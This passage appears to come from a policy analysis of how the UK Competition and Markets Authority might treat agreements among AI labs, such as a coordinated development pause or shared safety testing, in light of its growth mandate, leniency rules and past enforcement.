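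The CMA has become stricter about leniency. Since October 2025, a company that confesses after an investigation has started can no longer avoid its whole fine, and in most cases it can expect a reduction of at most 75%. The CMA has also put more effort into consumer law. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new consumer powers and had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April.

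The figures suggest that the CMA is starting fewer competition cases of its own and settling more of them, but they give no sign that it has begun to tolerate cartels. A secret pact between labs would probably be treated no more leniently now than in 2024.

### Two ways to read the growth mandate

Labs could see the growth policy as an invitation to cooperate. In its 2026/27 plan, the CMA promises to enable "legitimate, pro-growth collaboration", especially in priority sectors such as digital technology. It links safety to growth, describing its guidance on AI agents as a way to support "safe, trusted adoption". A lab could also argue that a serious accident would put businesses off AI for years.

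This tolerance can extend to prices that competitors set together, which competition authorities usually treat with suspicion. Several firms are developing a system that lets people authorise regular payments of varying size straight from their bank accounts, and it would charge a centrally set access fee. In January 2026 two financial regulators said they would not prioritise an investigation into the fee "at this stage". The CMA did not intend to take a different position, because it wanted to avoid deterring a scheme that might benefit consumers.

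The same policy could also make the CMA hostile to a slowdown. The government wants more innovation and faster progress with AI, and a limit on the pace of development would slow both. The CMA's plan includes action against conduct that stops innovative firms from entering a market or growing, and this could cover an expensive safety test designed by the largest labs.

Each reading seems right for a different kind of agreement. Hazard warnings and shared test methods could help labs release better products without slowing any of them down, so the CMA has good reason to encourage them. A joint pause conflicts with the growth policy unless the labs can show that the danger would do more economic damage than the delay. Even then, the labs would get less reassurance than the payment firms did, because the payment firms' regulators knew the scheme well and expected new legislation to cover it.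 AI has no equivalent regulator, and Reynolds opposes a law requiring independent tests.

The CMA might also leave foreign authorities to deal with a global pause, as the steer encourages it to do where their action would protect British customers. That would not determine whether the pause was lawful in the UK.

### Why a low priority is not an exemption

If the CMA announced that it would not prioritise investigating the four-week delay, the statement would cover only its own plans. Customers could still sue if the agreement failed the section 9 conditions, as they could after informal guidance.

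The CMA could also change its mind. The payments statement applies only "at this stage", and a government that wanted bolder enforcement could replace the steer without passing a law. Competition cases can outlast a government's priorities. The car makers' agreement not to pay for recycling ended in 2018, and the CMA fined them for it in 2025. A lab that signs an agreement to pause in 2026 because the CMA seems uninterested could have to defend it in the 2030s to officials under a different steer.
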